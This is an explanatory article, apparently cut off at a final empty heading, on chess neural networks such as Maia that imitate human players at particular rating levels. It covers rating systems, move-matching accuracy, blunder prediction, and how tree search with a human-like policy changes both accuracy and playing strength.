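# Chess networks trained to imitate human players at specific skill levels

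## Ratings, move prediction and tree search

A human-imitation network is a neural network trained on human chess moves to predict the move, good or bad, that a player of a certain strength would choose in a given position. It gets no reward for winning. Most chess programs try to find the best move, and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, both play far better than any human.

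The best-known of these networks is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. It uses AlphaZero's design but is trained on human games. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, it shows common human biases and makes many of the mistakes humans make. Maia-2 followed in 2024, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) presented Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. Two other groups used transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, which predicts thinking times and resignations as well as moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks only on games by players below a rating ceiling, to test whether a network could become stronger than every player it imitated.

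Such networks are well suited to being sparring partners and teaching tools. They are also useful for studying imitation as a training method, because chess has an enormous record of human decisions and a separate, well-tested measure of the players' skill.

### Ratings

That measure is the rating. Most chess ratings descend from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score is

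E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a 200-point lead the exponent is −0.5, and the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) work the result out to 0.7597, or about 76%. This is a share of the points and need not be a chance of winning. A player who wins 76 games in 100 and loses 24 has the same score as one who wins 52 and draws 48.

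After a game, the system adds K times the difference between actual and expected score to each player's rating. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* reports that the international chess federation, FIDE, sets K at 40 for newcomers and at 10 for established players above 2400. With K at 40, our 76% favourite gains about 10 points for a win and loses about 30 for a defeat. Researchers can also use the expected-score formula in reverse to rate a program from its results. A program that scores 60% against opponents rated 1500 is performing at about 1570.

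Elo's system treats every rating as equally precise, whether it rests on five games or five thousand. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) addresses this known weakness with a system that stores a measure of uncertainty with each rating. Ratings change a lot while the uncertainty is large and settle as results accumulate. If a player's results turn erratic, the uncertainty grows again, since the player's real strength may have changed.

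### Lichess

Almost all the human games in the following sections come from Lichess, a free, open-source chess site that publishes a database of its games. Lichess rates players with Glicko-2. A new account starts at 1500 ± 1000, which Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains as 95% confidence that the player's rating is between 500 and 2500. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

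Lichess sorts games by speed and gives each player a separate rating for each speed. It estimates each player's time for a game by adding 40 times the increment (the seconds a player gains with each move) to the starting time. A game with five minutes on the clock and a three-second increment counts as 7 minutes. Bullet games run from 30 seconds to just under 3 minutes, blitz from 3 to just under 8, and rapid from 8 to just under 25. Allie and Maia-3 learned only from blitz games. Over 40 moves, blitz allows roughly 5 to 12 seconds a move, so the players these two networks imitate had little time to calculate.

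A Lichess rating has no fixed meaning outside Lichess. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. According to the University at Buffalo notes, FIDE raised the lower end of its scale on March 1, 2024, and a player rated 1000 became a player rated 1400 with no change in skill. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns against comparing its ratings with those of Chess.com or FIDE, which rates over-the-board games, because the player pools and rating methods differ. A Lichess blitz rating of 2500 is therefore not equivalent to the FIDE rating of 2500 that a grandmaster needs.

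Engine ratings are even less comparable to human ratings. The strongest programs are rated above 3600, but on lists compiled from games between programs, with no built-in tie to any human pool. Berg also found that human underdogs score somewhat better than the Elo formula predicts, while engine underdogs score worse. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that the internal ratings of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, rank its own versions and cannot be read as Lichess ratings. A network's reported rating therefore means little unless the reader knows which opponents it played.

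### What the networks learn

A human-imitation network takes a position as input, and in some designs also the preceding moves and the players' ratings. Its main outputs are a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. In Maia-3 the value is a set of separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and in Allie it is a single number between −1 and 1.

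For each position from a real game, the policy network assigns probabilities to the possible moves and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the move the human played. The penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over the data, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

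A perfect learner under this loss would predict each move in the proportion that humans play it, errors included. Suppose that of all the players at some level who reach a certain position, 60% capture a pawn, 30% bring out a knight and 10% leave their queen hanging. If the network predicts exactly these proportions, its average penalty (with natural logarithms) is 0.90. If it instead gives the queen blunder 1% and the pawn capture 69%, the average penalty rises to 1.04, because one player in ten still leaves the queen hanging, and the penalty is large whenever someone plays a move the network rated so unlikely. In general, if q is the human distribution of moves and p is the network's, the average penalty equals the entropy of q, which the network cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when the two are identical.

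The rating-ceiling study by Zhang and colleagues derives a limit on playing strength. If many players supply the data, the optimal network reproduces the average of their move distributions. A network that picks its moves at random from that average will do, in expectation, as well as the average player in the group, so it cannot outperform the best one. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that moves are scored one at a time, and that every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. Real games satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. Still, the proof makes precise the intuition that a copy can't outdo the original, and it shows that the intuition might fail if the network turns its predictions into moves in a different way.

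Allie's value estimate is also learned from human games. Training penalizes the squared difference between the estimate and the game's final result, which is smallest on average when the estimate equals the average result. The value therefore predicts how people will do from a position, which can differ from the result under perfect play. If perfect play always wins an endgame, but the players in the data win it half the time and otherwise draw, its ideal value is halfway between a win and a draw.

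AlphaZero and Leela learn without human games. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, using a search (described below) to choose its moves. The policy then learns to predict the moves the search preferred, and the value learns to predict who won. Since the search plays better than the policy alone, the policy improves by imitating it, and the improved policy makes the next round of searching stronger. Monroe and colleagues describe this as repeatedly strengthening the model with search and distilling the stronger version's play back into the model. This is also a kind of imitation, but its target improves with the network and is shaped throughout by winning, whereas a database of human games is fixed.

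### From predictions to moves

A trained policy assigns a probability to each move, and the program must then choose one. In search-free play, it chooses after one pass through the network, without exploring any continuations. It can always take the most probable move, or it can draw a move at random according to the probabilities.

A setting called temperature covers the range between these. The program usually raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the 60, 30 and 10% of the example become about 78, 20 and 2%, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the pawn capture approaches 100%. Temperature doesn't change the network's weights, but it can change the quality of play considerably, because a low setting filters out mistakes that only a minority of players make.

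The alternative is tree search, in which the program explores possible continuations before it commits itself. The usual method for these networks is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, breaks it into four steps:

- Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree of continuations it has built so far, preferring moves that have done well but leaving some room for neglected ones.
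- Expansion: where the known tree ends, it adds a new position.
- Simulation: it estimates how good the new position is. The original method played random games to the end and counted the wins; programs of the AlphaZero type ask the network for a value.
- Back-propagation: it carries the estimate back up the path and updates the average of every position along it.

One pass through these steps is called a playout. After a fixed number of playouts, the program normally plays the move it has visited most often. During selection, the policy steers the search toward plausible moves, which saves effort on the rest. AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions or more before each move. With a human-imitation network, the same search uses a human-like policy and a value learned from the results of human games. It is not obvious beforehand whether search will make the network's choices look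 more human or less.

### Measuring imitation

The standard test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move is the one the human played. Researchers measure it on games kept out of training, often sorted into rating bands that are usually 100 points wide. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg discarded the first five moves by each side, since players know many openings by heart, and every move by a player with under 30 seconds left, since people that short of time play almost anything. Zhang and colleagues applied the same two filters when they tested Allie. These choices affect the score, so accuracies from different test sets don't compare well.

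No network can reach 100% accuracy. In the position with the pawn capture, the best prediction is the capture, which is right 60% of the time, because the network can't determine from the position which players will overlook the queen. The highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average, over all its positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move. Some disagreement doesn't involve error, as when two moves are equally good and players have different tastes. Strong players differ even on the first move. Of the top-level games that Klein looked up on Lichess, over a million began with the king's pawn advancing two squares and 574 with the leftmost pawn advancing one. Monroe and colleagues note that perfect accuracy is also impossible on Leela's self-play games, because the process involves chance and many positions have several best moves.

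No one knows exactly how accurately human moves can be predicted. Measuring the limit would require many players of the same rating to face the same position, but outside the opening and a few simple endings, most positions occur only once. An accuracy of 50% might therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it. A network that gives one answer regardless of rating faces a further limit, because players rated 1100 and 1900 often choose different moves and a single prediction cannot match both. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore also wanted a network aimed at a given level to predict that level best and do worse on both weaker and stronger players.

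Accuracy also depends only on the move the network rates most probable. A network that predicts 60, 30 and 10% has the same accuracy as one that puts all its probability on the pawn capture, though only the first has learned how often people hang the queen. High accuracy doesn't imply strong play either, since a perfect imitator of weak players would play weakly if it drew its moves from its predictions.

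The cases that follow address two questions. The first is whether copying humans limits how strong a network can become. The averaging argument suggests a limit only for a network that samples its moves at temperature 1, so it doesn't cover networks that use a low temperature or search. The second is whether copying humans limits how far ahead a network plans. When a person gives up a rook because it forces checkmate three moves later, the network's target for that position is only the sacrifice itself. To predict it in a single pass, the network must either work out some of the continuation internally or recognize the kind of position in which such sacrifices succeed. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these, so the second question also calls for examining the network's internal computations.

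## Maia's nine networks for nine rating bands

Before Maia, computer opponents for ordinary players were usually strong engines that had been weakened. Lichess, for example, offered eight levels of Stockfish, each limited to looking a fixed number of moves ahead. People could beat the lower levels, but two players can lose equally often while making quite different mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore asked whether a weakened engine chooses the moves a weaker human would choose. Many players felt that it didn't, but nobody seemed to have measured it.

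Maia's developers built nine test sets from Lichess games played in December 2019, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each set draws on 10,000 games in which both players were rated in that band. After they excluded bullet games and applied the filters for opening moves and low clocks described above, each set had about 500,000 positions. At that size, chance should shift a measured accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point.

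### Weakened engines

The 15 versions of Stockfish tested, limited to search depths of 1 to 15, matched between 33 and 41% of human moves. Every version, including the one that searches a single move ahead, predicted the strongest players best. Depth 15, for example, matched about 36% of the moves of 1100-rated players and 41% of those of 1900-rated players. If a shallow search made Stockfish resemble a weak human, the shallow versions would have predicted weak players best.

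Stockfish's accuracy at predicting human moves also had little to do with how well a version played. On the 1900 band, accuracy was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, although they differ considerably in strength. The strongest version available was generally the best at predicting weak players' moves. A likely reason is that a depth limit produces mistakes unlike those people make. An engine that searches five moves deep finds every threat within those five moves and none after them, whereas people overlook threats one move away and still find some long combinations.

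Another way to weaken an engine such as Leela is to stop its training early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of training. The strongest matched 46.0% of moves in the 1900 band, more than any version of Stockfish, which fits a common opinion among players that Leela's style is more human. But each version's accuracy barely changed with the human players' ratings. The version with an internal rating of 2700 matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

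The weakest versions of Leela, with internal ratings of 1000 and 1600, did best at matching the moves of players in the 1100 band, as weak human-like engines should. But they matched only 26.3% and 31.4% of those moves. An early version of Leela is weak because it has learned little since it started with random weights, and its mistakes are evidently not those of human beginners.

### The design of Maia

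Maia keeps Leela's network design, which treats the board somewhat like an image. Its input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids, called planes, which mark where each type of piece stands. Each layer computes new planes from the old ones, combining the values on each square with those on the squares around it. The layers are paired into residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. Maia has six blocks with 64 planes each. Leela Chess Zero lists typical sizes for its networks from 10 blocks of 128 planes to 24 blocks of 320. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried the largest of these sizes for Maia, but it was only slightly more accurate and required much more computation.

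Maia consists of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network trained on 12 million games, four million each from 2017, 2018 and 2019, in which both players belonged to its band. Like the test sets, the training data excluded bullet games and all moves after either player had fallen below 30 seconds. Training ran for 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million positions per network, counting repeats. Maia predicts the most probable legal move without tree search, because even a small search lowered its accuracy.

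The networks are very small, with roughly 870,000 weights each and 8 million in total. This estimate comes from a copy of the 1100 network that Xmaster6y posted in *lczerolens-demo*, which takes up 3.48 megabytes, at the usual four bytes per weight. The design leads to a similar figure, since the twelve layers in the six blocks need about 440,000 weights and the input and output layers account for most of the rest. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives much higher figures that the released files don't support, 10.3 million weights per network and 92 million for all nine. Monroe and colleagues use the 92 million total when they compare Maia with later networks, so claims that later networks beat Maia with fewer weights need checking against the lower total.

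### Does Maia use earlier moves?

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that also giving Maia the preceding 12 moves, six by each player, raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Earlier moves can help predict a person's next move because they show what the player is planning or has failed to notice, although the best move in a position hardly ever depends on how the position arose.

Later papers disagree about how much of the game's history Maia takes as input. Tang and colleagues write that earlier models took the six most recent positions. In the Allie paper, Zhang and colleagues write that Maia's input lacks the full move history, and Monroe and colleagues list Maia as using no history.

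CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the code repository of the Toronto group behind Maia, provides the nine networks as Leela weight files, which users run inside Leela's own program. *Maia Chess ONNX Models (Opset 15)*, a conversion of these files for use in web browsers, gives the input as 112 planes in Leela's encoding. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks with Specific Kernels for Computer Chess*, by Goudet, Joshi and Cazenave, thirteen planes describe each position: six for each side's pieces and one that marks repetitions. The encoding includes the current position and the seven before it, plus eight planes for facts such as the right to castle.

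The released Maias therefore take seven earlier positions into account, fewer than the 12 moves in the 2020 description. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. A benchmark that gives Maia only the current position probably understates its accuracy.

### Accuracy in each band

All nine Maias predicted human moves better than any version of Stockfish or Leela did in the bands from 1100 to 1900. Each Maia's accuracy rose to a single peak and fell on both sides, a pattern no weakened engine had shown. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8% and Maia 1900 at 52.9%. The lowest accuracy of any Maia in these bands was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, which equaled the strongest Leela's best result.

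Tang and colleagues later retested the networks on the same month of games, with the players sorted into three wider groups. Their results, in percent of moves matched, show both the size of Maia's lead and the effect of choosing the right Maia:

| Program | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
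| Leela 3200 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |

For players rated up to 1600, even the least suitable Maia in the table beats Leela by more than 8 points, and the most suitable one adds another 3. Most of the improvement over Leela therefore comes from training on human games, and a smaller part from training on players of similar strength. The choice of Maia matters more for players rated over 2000, where Maia 1100 falls behind Leela but Maia 1900 leads it by more than 5 points. Maia 1900 does this even though all its training games came from weaker players.

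Most of the networks predict moves best in a band slightly above the one they were trained on. Maia 1100 did best in the 1200 band, Maia 1300 in the 1400 band and Maia 1500 in the 1700 band. This may be because stronger players are more consistent and therefore easier to predict, or because Maia always gives the most popular move. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues liken Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. The players' individual mistakes tend to average out, so the committee's choices would resemble those of somewhat better players. The group also reports that each Maia plays above its band.

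McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another. Maias trained two bands apart, such as 1100 and 1300, chose the same move in 77 to 79% of positions, and Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 did so in 65%. Every pair of Maias they compared agreed more often than any Maia did with Leela or Stockfish. The closest of these other engines was the strongest Leela, which agreed with Maia 1900 in 63% of positions but matched only 46% of the moves of actual 1900-rated players. This gap also fits the committee comparison, since the most popular human move is good more often than a single player's move.

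### Is there an 1100-rated style?

The Maia team had thought that weak players might play good moves with random blunders mixed in, and that stronger players might do the same with fewer blunders. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) argues that the results rule this out, because random blunders are unpredictable and there would be no "1100-rated style" to learn. The argument holds against the simplest version of the idea. If blunders were scattered at random over the legal moves, the most common move at every level would usually be a good one. All nine networks would then learn to predict nearly the same moves, and each would do best on the strongest players. In fact, Maia 1100 predicts 1100-rated players better than Maia 1900 does, so 1100-rated and 1900-rated players must differ in the moves they prefer and not just in how often they blunder.

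In one of the team's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the black queen, or use the same pawn to make a capture that opens lines on that side of the board. The push is tempting but wrong, because the queen takes something else and White loses most of the advantage. The Maias from 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which the human in the game played, while those from 1500 to 1900 predict the capture.

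To see how accuracy depends on the quality of the human's move, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had Stockfish evaluate the positions at depth 15. They converted each evaluation into a chance of winning by looking up how often Lichess players won from positions with that score. All the programs predicted good moves better than bad ones. Maia's accuracy was above 60% on the best moves and about 25% on the worst blunders, such as letting the opponent take a queen for nothing. That is high for a choice among perhaps 20 or more legal moves, and it means that about a quarter of these blunders were the network's top prediction. Almost every Maia did better than every Leela at every level of move quality.

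Some of the remaining errors come from the stable habits of individual players, which a network trained only on a rating band cannot predict. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* describes an experiment that continued a finished Maia's training on the games of one person. For players with at least 10,000 games, accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, and for some it reached 65%. With fewer games, the ordinary Maia often remained the better predictor. The personal networks could also identify which of 400 people had played a set of ten games. The network trained on that person matched the most moves 86% of the time.

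### A separate network for blunders

It might be more useful for a teaching program to predict whether a player is about to blunder than to predict the exact move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained other networks to do this. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning, calculated from Stockfish's scores as before, by at least 10 percentage points. The data came from the Lichess games, about a tenth of the total, for which a user had requested a computer analysis. The training set, from April 2017 to September 2019, contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set, from October 2019, had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

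Each method was run in two versions. One received only the board position, and the other also received the players' ratings, the share of time left on each clock and Stockfish's score for the position.

| Method | Board only | With the additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual network, similar in size to Maia | 67.7% | 71.7% |

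The random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, learned from only 3 million moves, so the difference in performance between it and the networks reflects the amount of data as well as the method. Part of the benefit of the additional information may also be trivial, because a player whose chance of winning is below 10% cannot lose another 10 percentage points, and Stockfish's score shows when this is the case.

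A network with 71.7% accuracy on a balanced test would also raise many false alarms in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. If one move in ten is a blunder and the network is equally accurate on blunders and sound moves, then in 1,000 moves it would flag 72 of the 100 blunders and 255 of the 900 sound moves, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. The network still did far better on this task than the move-predicting Maias.

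The networks predicted the blunders of groups more accurately than those of individuals. For about a million positions that had occurred more than ten times each, they had to predict whether more than 10% of the players who reached the position blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping the decisions removes some of the noise. The sample is also narrow, since nearly all the positions come from openings and late endgames.

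### Twelve million games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg remark that 12 million games are enough to take Leela, which learns by self-play, from random moves to a rating of 3000, which they call superhuman. Each Maia learned to predict amateurs' moves from the same number of human games, so the comparison supports their point that Maia had plenty of data. It is not a controlled test of self-play against imitation, because it holds the number of games equal and the general network design similar but controls for little else.

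A self-play game contains much more information than a human game. According to Monroe and colleagues, generating one typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position. Goudet and colleagues describe the result as a target that assigns a probability to every possible move, whereas a human game supplies only the move the player chose. Leela's training games also improve as the network learns, while Maia's stay at the same level.

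Leela's networks are also usually much larger than Maia's, and Leela's rating of 3000 is on its own internal scale, not that of Lichess. That rating is probably for a version of Leela that searches before it moves, which Maia does not do. The most important difference is that Maia was trained to predict amateurs' moves, including their mistakes, so a Maia that played at 3000 would have failed at its task. To measure how much imitation itself reduces playing strength, researchers would have to train identical networks on equal numbers of human and engine positions, have both choose their moves in the same way, and rate them against the same opponents.

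## What happens when tree search is added to Maia

Maia plays without search, and CSSLab tells users to limit Leela's program to a single position per move. The reason is a test in the 2020 paper, in which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 ten playouts of MCTS before each prediction. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more playouts made no further difference. This seems to suggest that search makes a network both stronger and less human.

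Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran a similar test on the released Maia networks and got the opposite result. They used 50 playouts and varied one number, the exploration constant c, which controls how closely the search keeps to the network's policy. A high c keeps it close. This is the percentage of human moves each version matched:

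| Network and players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

At the best setting of c, search adds 0.2 points for Maia 1100, 0.5 for Maia 1500 and 1.1 for Maia 1900. The standard errors are about 0.1 or less, so only the first gain is marginal. At the lowest setting, all three networks do worse than without search, and Maia 1100 loses 3.7 points. Search can therefore make the same network's predictions more or less human, depending on c.

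### How the search selects moves

In the selection step of each playout, the program follows, at every position, the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, from the point of view of the side to move. Jacob and colleagues count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. P is the probability the policy gave the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has chosen any move in this position, and n is the number of times it has chosen this move.

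The second term is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the search eventually tries moves it has neglected.

Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the search has tried them seven and three times. Their values so far are 0 and 0.2. With c = 2, the totals are 0.55 for the popular move and 0.67 for the other, so the other gets the next playout. With c = 10, the totals are 2.77 and 2.57, so the popular move gets it despite its lower value.

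The same rule selects the opponent's replies. With Maia's policy, the search mostly explores replies that a player at that level would likely make, and Maia's value then estimates how such players would do from the resulting position. Stockfish's search, by contrast, looks for the best reply.

The rule needs a Q for every move, but a move the search has never tried has none. Jacob and colleagues give it the plain average value of the moves already tried in that position. They note that other programs treat an untried move as a loss or use the running average for the position, sometimes minus a fixed amount, and that published work often omits this detail.

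When the playouts are finished, each move's share of the visits becomes the program's new policy.

### A penalty for departing from the human policy

The selection rule was a handmade heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what it accomplishes. They showed that the visit shares approximate the policy π that maximizes

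(the sum over all moves of π × Q) − λ × KL(P, π)

The sum is the program's expected value when it draws its move from π. KL(P, π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy P and the new policy π, and λ is the weight of this penalty. If visits could be split into fractions, each playout would go to the move that raises the total fastest.

When the prior move probabilities P come from a network like Maia, MCTS already compromises between playing well and playing like a person. Grill and colleagues give the weight on staying close to P as λ = c√N / (A + N), where c is the exploration constant, N is the number of simulations, and A is the number of legal moves. In a long search, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search with the same c moves further from human play.

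In Jacob and colleagues' paper, the formula instead has a plus sign before the penalty and a weight proportional to c√N. The plus sign must be a slip. It would reward departures from human play, and the total would have no maximum, because the divergence grows without limit as π approaches zero for any move that people play. The abstract of the version published in 2022 also describes algorithms that "penalize KL divergence". An appendix gives the weight for the chess experiments as c√N / N, which shrinks as N grows, as in Grill and colleagues' analysis. The first of the 50 visits goes to the current position itself, so N is 49 and λ is c/7.

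### An example with two moves

Take the two moves from before, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0 and 0.2. A difference of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 is a tenth of a point per game, so the popular move is roughly a blunder by the Maia team's definition. Grill and colleagues derive the best compromise as

π = λP / (α − Q)

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

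With λ = 1, α is about 1.07. The popular move gets a probability of 0.7/1.07, or 0.65, and the better move gets 0.3/0.87, or 0.35, so the search hardly changes the prediction. With λ = 0.1, α is about 0.242. The popular move drops to 0.29 and the better move rises to 0.71, so the move that fewer people play now has the higher probability.

The two moves are tied at λ = 0.25, which corresponds to c = 1.75 in a search with 49 visits. The popular move would still rank first at the table's c values of 10, 5 and 2, but would rank second at 1 and 0.5.

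More generally, when there are two moves, the better one becomes the search's first choice if its advantage in value is greater than 2λ times the other's lead in probability. At c = 5, an advantage of 0.1 can overturn a lead of only 7 percentage points, such as 53 to 47%. At c = 0.5, the same advantage overturns a lead of 70 points, such as 85 to 15%. This suggests why search predicts people better when it is kept close to the network's probabilities. It then changes the first choice mainly where the network gave the moves nearly equal probability or where the popular move is much worse, and a little calculation may change a person's mind in those cases too. A search that is allowed to stray further also changes the first choice where people overwhelmingly play the slightly worse move.

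The exact form of the penalty seems to matter less than its weight. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from π to P, gives 0.66 and 0.34 in the example for λ = 1, and 0.24 and 0.76 for λ = 0.1. Jacob and colleagues used that version for the board game Diplomacy and report that the choice was not critical for their purposes.

### Why did accuracy fall in 2020?

Jacob and colleagues attribute the Maia group's poor results with search to using a standard engine's parameters. They were referring to the group's other 2020 paper, on predicting individual players, but the explanation may well apply to the original test too. Engine developers choose parameters to win games, and predicting human moves best requires different ones.

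However, a low exploration constant alone does not seem to explain the result. Even at c = 0.5, Maia 1100 lost 3.7 points and Maia 1900 only 0.8, while the loss in 2020 was 5 to 10 points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do not state their constant or other search settings, so any fuller explanation is inference.

Ten playouts may be too few, but if this were the main cause, more playouts should have helped, and they didn't. Grill and colleagues point out that visit shares are coarse in a short search, and that after the search finds a good move, it may need many more playouts before the shares reflect this. They also derive a bound on how far a move's share can be from its ideal probability, assuming the ideal stays fixed during the search. With 30 legal moves, the bound is 0.73 after 10 visits and 0.37 after 49, so it guarantees very little in a short search. Each value also rests on only a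 few network evaluations, and an error in one of them could change the choice of move.

How the search valued untried moves could also have mattered, since a search of ten playouts never reaches most of the legal moves. The most likely explanation is still a combination of settings that tied the search too loosely to Maia's policy. That doesn't fit perfectly either, because the penalty weakens as the search gets longer, so accuracy should have kept falling as playouts were added. Rerunning the 2020 test with several constants and several ways of valuing untried moves would probably settle the question.

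### The gain in strength

Jacob and colleagues also had Maia 1900 with search play 1,000 games per setting against Maia 1900 without search. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.3. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| c | Change in accuracy (points) | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | 72.2% | 62.4% |
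| 5 | +0.8 | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| 2 | +1.1 | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| 1 | +0.6 | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 94.4% | 94.7% |

At c = 1, the searching version scored over 92% and still predicted human moves better than the plain network did. Gains in strength reduce prediction accuracy only when c is below 2. By the Elo formula, a score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 345 points and 92.2% to about 430.

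The search used the same weights as its opponent, with no further training and no games by stronger players, so Maia 1900 contains considerably more chess knowledge than it uses when it plays without search. A low temperature also brings out some of this knowledge. At c = 10, the searching version's score falls from 72% to 62% when both sides play at temperature 0.3, probably because much of the benefit of such a cautious search comes from filtering out unlikely mistakes, which a low temperature does anyway. At c = 2 and below, the temperature makes little difference to the score, so most of the benefit there must come from looking ahead.

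These leads were measured against Maia itself, so they can't be added to a Lichess rating. Jacob and colleagues did not test the searching version against people, and its lead over human opponents might be smaller, because in these games the search predicted the opponent's replies with the same network that chose them. The researchers still argue that Maia 1900 is much weaker than the players it imitates, and that a well-tuned search would bring it closer to them in both strength and choice of moves.

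### Does search improve the whole prediction?

Accuracy considers only the top move, so Jacob and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss. They calculated the move probabilities with Grill and colleagues' formula, using the values from the search, rather than using visit shares. The search sometimes never visits the human's move, and a probability of zero for that move would make the loss infinite.

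For Maia 1900, the loss fell from 1.440 without search to 1.418 at c = 2, so the geometric mean probability given to the human's move rose from 23.7% to 24.2%. For Maia 1500, the loss fell from 1.476 to 1.465 at c = 5. The improvements were small but several times the standard error, which was at most about 0.0033.

At c = 1, Maia 1900's accuracy was 0.6 points higher than without search, but its loss was about the same, at 1.443. At that setting, search picks the most popular move more often but no longer improves the estimates of how often people play the other moves. For a sparring partner that samples its moves from the policy, c = 2 would be the safer choice.

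### Stronger players and longer games

The benefit of search grows with the players' ratings, and the best constant falls from 5 for Maia 1100 and Maia 1500 to 2 for Maia 1900. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value. To their surprise, search helped each Maia even more when it predicted players rated above the band it was trained on. As people improve, their play seems to change somewhat as a network's play does when search is added but kept close to the network's own predictions.

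Search also helps more when players have more time. The table lists the gain in percentage points at the best constant, with the games in order of Lichess's estimate of their length for each player:

| Starting time and increment | Estimated length | Gain, Maia 1500 | Gain, Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 3 min | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 min + 2 s | 4 min 20 s | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 min | 5 min | 0.5 | 1.3 |
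| 5 min + 3 s | 7 min | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 min | 10 min | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 15 min + 15 s | 25 min | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Some of these categories contain few games, and the accuracies used to calculate the gains have standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.6 points, so the exact order of the gains is unreliable. The upward trend for Maia 1900 is fairly clear. For Maia 1500 the gain is smallest in the fastest games and roughly level from 7 minutes on.

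Both patterns fit the idea that people calculate and that search imitates their calculation. But strong players and players with plenty of time also choose better moves, so any method that shifts the predictions toward better moves should improve the predictions most for these players, whether or not it imitates how people think. The experiments don't distinguish this simpler explanation from the first.

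The method also works in Go. Search with 50 playouts at c = 2 raised the accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the network with search scored 88% against the same network without it.

### Estimating how much people search

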